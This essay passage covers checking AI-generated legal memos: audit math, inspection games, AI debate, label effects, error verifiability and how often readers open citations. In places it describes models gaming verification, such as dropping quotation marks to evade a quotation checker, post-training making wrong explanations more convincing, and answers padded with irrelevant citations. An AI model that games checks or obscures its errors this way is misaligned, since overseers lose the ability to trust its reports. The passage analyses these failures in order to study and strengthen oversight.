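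In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a November 2026 commentary, Markus Brinsa reports that the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and didn't sanction his firm. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training.

A program that matches quotations would probably have flagged the original sentences. After the correction, it would have had no quotations to check, even though the description of the law was still wrong. The lawyer may have been in a hurry rather than trying to avoid scrutiny, and a single case can't show how common this is. But removing a quotation is easier than fixing the claim, and a model trained with a penalty for false quotations could learn to do the same.

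If a quotation fails the check, the checker should escalate the whole sentence and keep it on the list until someone has read the case. Software could also compare the two drafts and flag any sentence that lost its quotation marks but kept its wording.

### Time to check one thing

A reader with little time can use the writer's own account of the evidence to help decide which claim to check. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who knows all the facts and wants a listener to accept a request, whether or not the facts justify it. The listener can verify only one fact and can't punish the speaker for lying.

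One of their examples can be adapted to the bakery's memo. Suppose an argument is sound only if at least two of the three cases it cites support it. Each case is as likely to support it as not, so there are eight equally likely combinations. The lawyer has time to read only one case. The model that wrote the memo has correctly identified which cases support the argument, and it writes to get the argument accepted.

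| The lawyer's rule | Expected mistakes across the 8 situations |
|---|---|
| Read the case that the model recommends, and accept if it is good | 3 |
| Accept if the model can point to a good case among the first two | 2 |
| Have the model name two good cases, toss a coin to pick one, and accept if it is good | 1.5 |

If the model can choose which case the lawyer reads, it needs only one good case, so the lawyer wrongly accepts all three situations with exactly one good case. Limiting the choice to the first two cases removes one of those mistakes. If the model must instead name two cases and the lawyer tosses a coin to choose which to read, a model with two good cases always passes. A model with only one good case must also name a bad one, which the lawyer reads half the time. Each of the three situations then has a 50% chance of a mistake, so the expected number of mistakes is 1.5.

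No rule can do better. One group of situations contains the sound one, where only cases 1 and 2 are good, and two unsound ones, where only case 1 or only case 2 is good. A model in one of the unsound situations could also provide whatever the lawyer accepts as proof in the sound one after reading one case, so the chances of a mistake in the three situations must add up to at least 1. The same is true for the other two pairs of cases. Every situation with one good case belongs to two of these groups, so the smallest total that satisfies all three constraints is 1.5.

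When two facts matter, requiring one very strong piece of evidence may work better than checking one of two moderate pieces at random. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, two facts each have a value from 1 to 5, and the request is justified if the values add up to at least 7. The best rule is to accept only if the speaker can show a 5. This rule gives the wrong result in 5 of the 25 combinations, rejecting 3 and 4, 4 and 3, and 4 and 4, and accepting 1 and 5, and 5 and 1. Asking for both values and verifying one at random would produce an expected 7 mistakes.

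These rules depend on the speaker knowing the facts. If the model cannot distinguish at all between good and bad cases among the three, the coin-toss rule is the same as reading a case at random, and the expected number of mistakes rises from 1.5 to 2.

### Random checks with a penalty

If the checker can also impose a penalty, random checks can change what people write. Game theorists studied this in the 1960s while working out how to inspect for violations of arms-control treaties, and their models became known as inspection games.

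Suppose a junior lawyer saves $50 of effort by citing a case without reading it. A senior lawyer audits a random share q of the cases, and an audit exposes an unread case 95% of the time. The penalty is $1,500. Reading the case is worth the effort if

**q × 0.95 × $1,500 ≥ $50**

which requires q to be at least 3.5%. Auditing two of 40 cases would be enough. But the choice has to be unpredictable. If the senior lawyer always audits the first two cases, the junior lawyer can read those and skip the other 38. Software that checks only quotations has the same weakness, because it puts no pressure on anyone to get the holdings right.

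The audit's effect also depends on what it can detect. The junior lawyer may still describe an unread case correctly and, at the hypothetical error rate used earlier, would misstate only 5% of unread cases. If the penalty applies only to misstatements, the senior lawyer has to audit 70% of the cases to have the same effect. Asking the junior lawyer to explain the cases in person would reveal more about which ones they had read.

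Audits are hard to keep up once they work. With $10,000 at stake on each case, a $50 audit pays for itself only while about one case in ten goes unread. If all the junior lawyers read the cases, a senior lawyer who looks only at the errors found will see the audits as a waste and stop doing them. The junior lawyers then have no reason to keep reading. A firm can avoid this by committing to an audit rate in advance.

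Audits like those in OMVV can measure a deployed model's errors and adjust its thresholds, but they can't deter the model, because it doesn't respond to fines. Penalties can work during training. If a developer checks a random tenth of the answers and multiplies the penalty by ten, the model gets the same average reward as if every answer were checked, though the signal is noisier. Checking fewer answers may make it practical to train on careful checks of whether sources support claims, instead of relying on quick checks that the sources exist.

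### Letting an opponent choose

Random checks waste effort on claims that nobody doubts. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having a second AI system choose what to check. Two models argue for different answers, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. The judge only has to examine the point where the dispute ends up. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, an opponent who knows which one can point the judge to it.

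In theory, a judge with limited computing power who can only check a proof can settle the problems in NP. With ideal debaters, the same judge could settle those in PSPACE, a class researchers believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a program had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. The debates with verified quotations described earlier are a later test of the same idea.

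Debate has a known weakness with long arguments. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could build an argument from many plausible steps, one of them false, without either side knowing which. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to show where the error is. If one step in 100 is false, checking a step at random would find it 1% of the time. The judge can't reject every long argument, because many sound ones look the same. The bakery's claim about its lost sales could have this problem if it rests on an economic model with hundreds of assumptions.

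In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way around this. One model breaks the claim into steps, and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true. They proved that the honest side can win without needing far more computing power than its opponent, provided that small errors in those estimates don't change the final answer. It is still unknown whether real arguments meet that condition.

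Courts already rely on opponents to find errors. In the Delaware case, the other side found the false quotations within five days and, after the correction, pointed out that the descriptions of the cases were still wrong. The bakery's lawyer has no opponent to do this before filing, but could ask a second model which claim the supplier would attack first, and begin by checking that claim.

### What a missing label suggests

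Partial checking also affects readers. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear, Evan Collins and David Rand studied warnings on false news headlines with 5,271 participants. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. But people who saw warnings on some headlines found the false headlines without warnings more accurate than people who saw no warnings at all did. Readers apparently took a missing warning as a sign that the headline had passed a check.

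A second experiment, with 1,568 participants, asked which headlines people would consider sharing. The table gives the share of false headlines they chose.

| Labels that participants saw | False headlines with a warning | False headlines without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| The same warnings, plus "verified" on some true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% |

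The "verified" label removed the side effect, probably because it made clear that a headline with no label hadn't been checked. The size of the side effect is uncertain. Another 2020 study, by Katherine Clayton and colleagues, found that similar labels didn't change how accurate unlabeled headlines seemed. Both studies used news headlines, and people may read a memo differently if they asked for it.

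Trusting an unflagged claim is reasonable if the reader's only mistake is about which claims the software checks. Suppose 5% of the holdings in a memo are misstated, and a lawyer believes that the software checks every claim and catches 80% of the errors. The lawyer would then estimate that an unflagged holding has about a 1% chance of being wrong. If the software doesn't check holdings, the chance is still 5%. A tool that puts a green mark beside the *Harlow* citation should therefore put "not checked" beside the holding.

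### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A tool can show an explanation instead of a label and let readers judge the answer. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely help people make better decisions with AI, because most explanations don't let them verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does let them verify it, since anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A paragraph on why the bakery has a strong case doesn't give the owner a similar way to check the answer.

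In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measure called error verifiability. They sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a rater who sees only the answer judges it correctly. They then show raters the explanation as well and calculate the share of correct judgments in each group. The score is the average of the four shares. If 90% of a model's answers are right, a rater who accepts every answer will be correct 90% of the time but score only 0.5, because wrong answers count for half of the score.

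Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to mathematics problems and were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, which could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the explanations helped. Three small language models acting as raters improved from 55% to 85% when given the explanations. They had been answering without reasoning first, and when allowed to reason, they reached 85% without the explanations.

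Most of the other results rely on model raters. Post-training made two open models much more accurate but barely changed their error verifiability. Errors by one of them, Tulu3.1-8B, on school mathematics became harder to detect after preference training. Among wrong answers that had looked right without an explanation, raters who saw the explanation caught 72% before this training and 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made the explanations for wrong answers more convincing. In a comparison of seven models, the most accurate ones tended to have some of the lowest error verifiability scores.

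Rewriting the explanations in a different style didn't help, nor did matching their wording to the model's confidence, but two methods that added information did. For mathematics, one method compared the answer with the model's other attempts and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, the other added the results of an outside fact-check. These results fit Fok and Weld's argument. They also suggest that showing a passage from the source is better than giving a longer explanation in the model's own words, though the study didn't test explanations that included quotations.

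### How often readers open the sources

Evidence helps only readers who look at it, and few do. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. On Google results pages with an AI summary, they clicked a source in the summary in 1% of visits. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found in 2020 that readers of English Wikipedia clicked a reference about once in every 300 page views. They did so more often when the page was short or low-quality, which suggests that many wanted more information rather than proof.

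Wikipedia can work well with so few checks because thousands of people read the same page and any of them can correct it. The bakery's memo may have only one reader, and if that person doesn't open the opinion, nobody will.

Citations can raise readers' trust in an answer even when they are irrelevant to it. In a study reported in 2025, Yifan Ding and colleagues gave people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some chosen at random. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even random ones, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. People who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check, so checking may not explain all of that difference.

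Mihran Miroyan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Search Arena*, a collection of more than 24,000 conversations in which people compared two AI systems that could search the web. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. If developers train models on such votes, they reward the number of citations, as Naboulsi's simple scorer does. Paying raters to open the sources before they vote would make the training data more expensive, but the votes would then depend on what the sources say.
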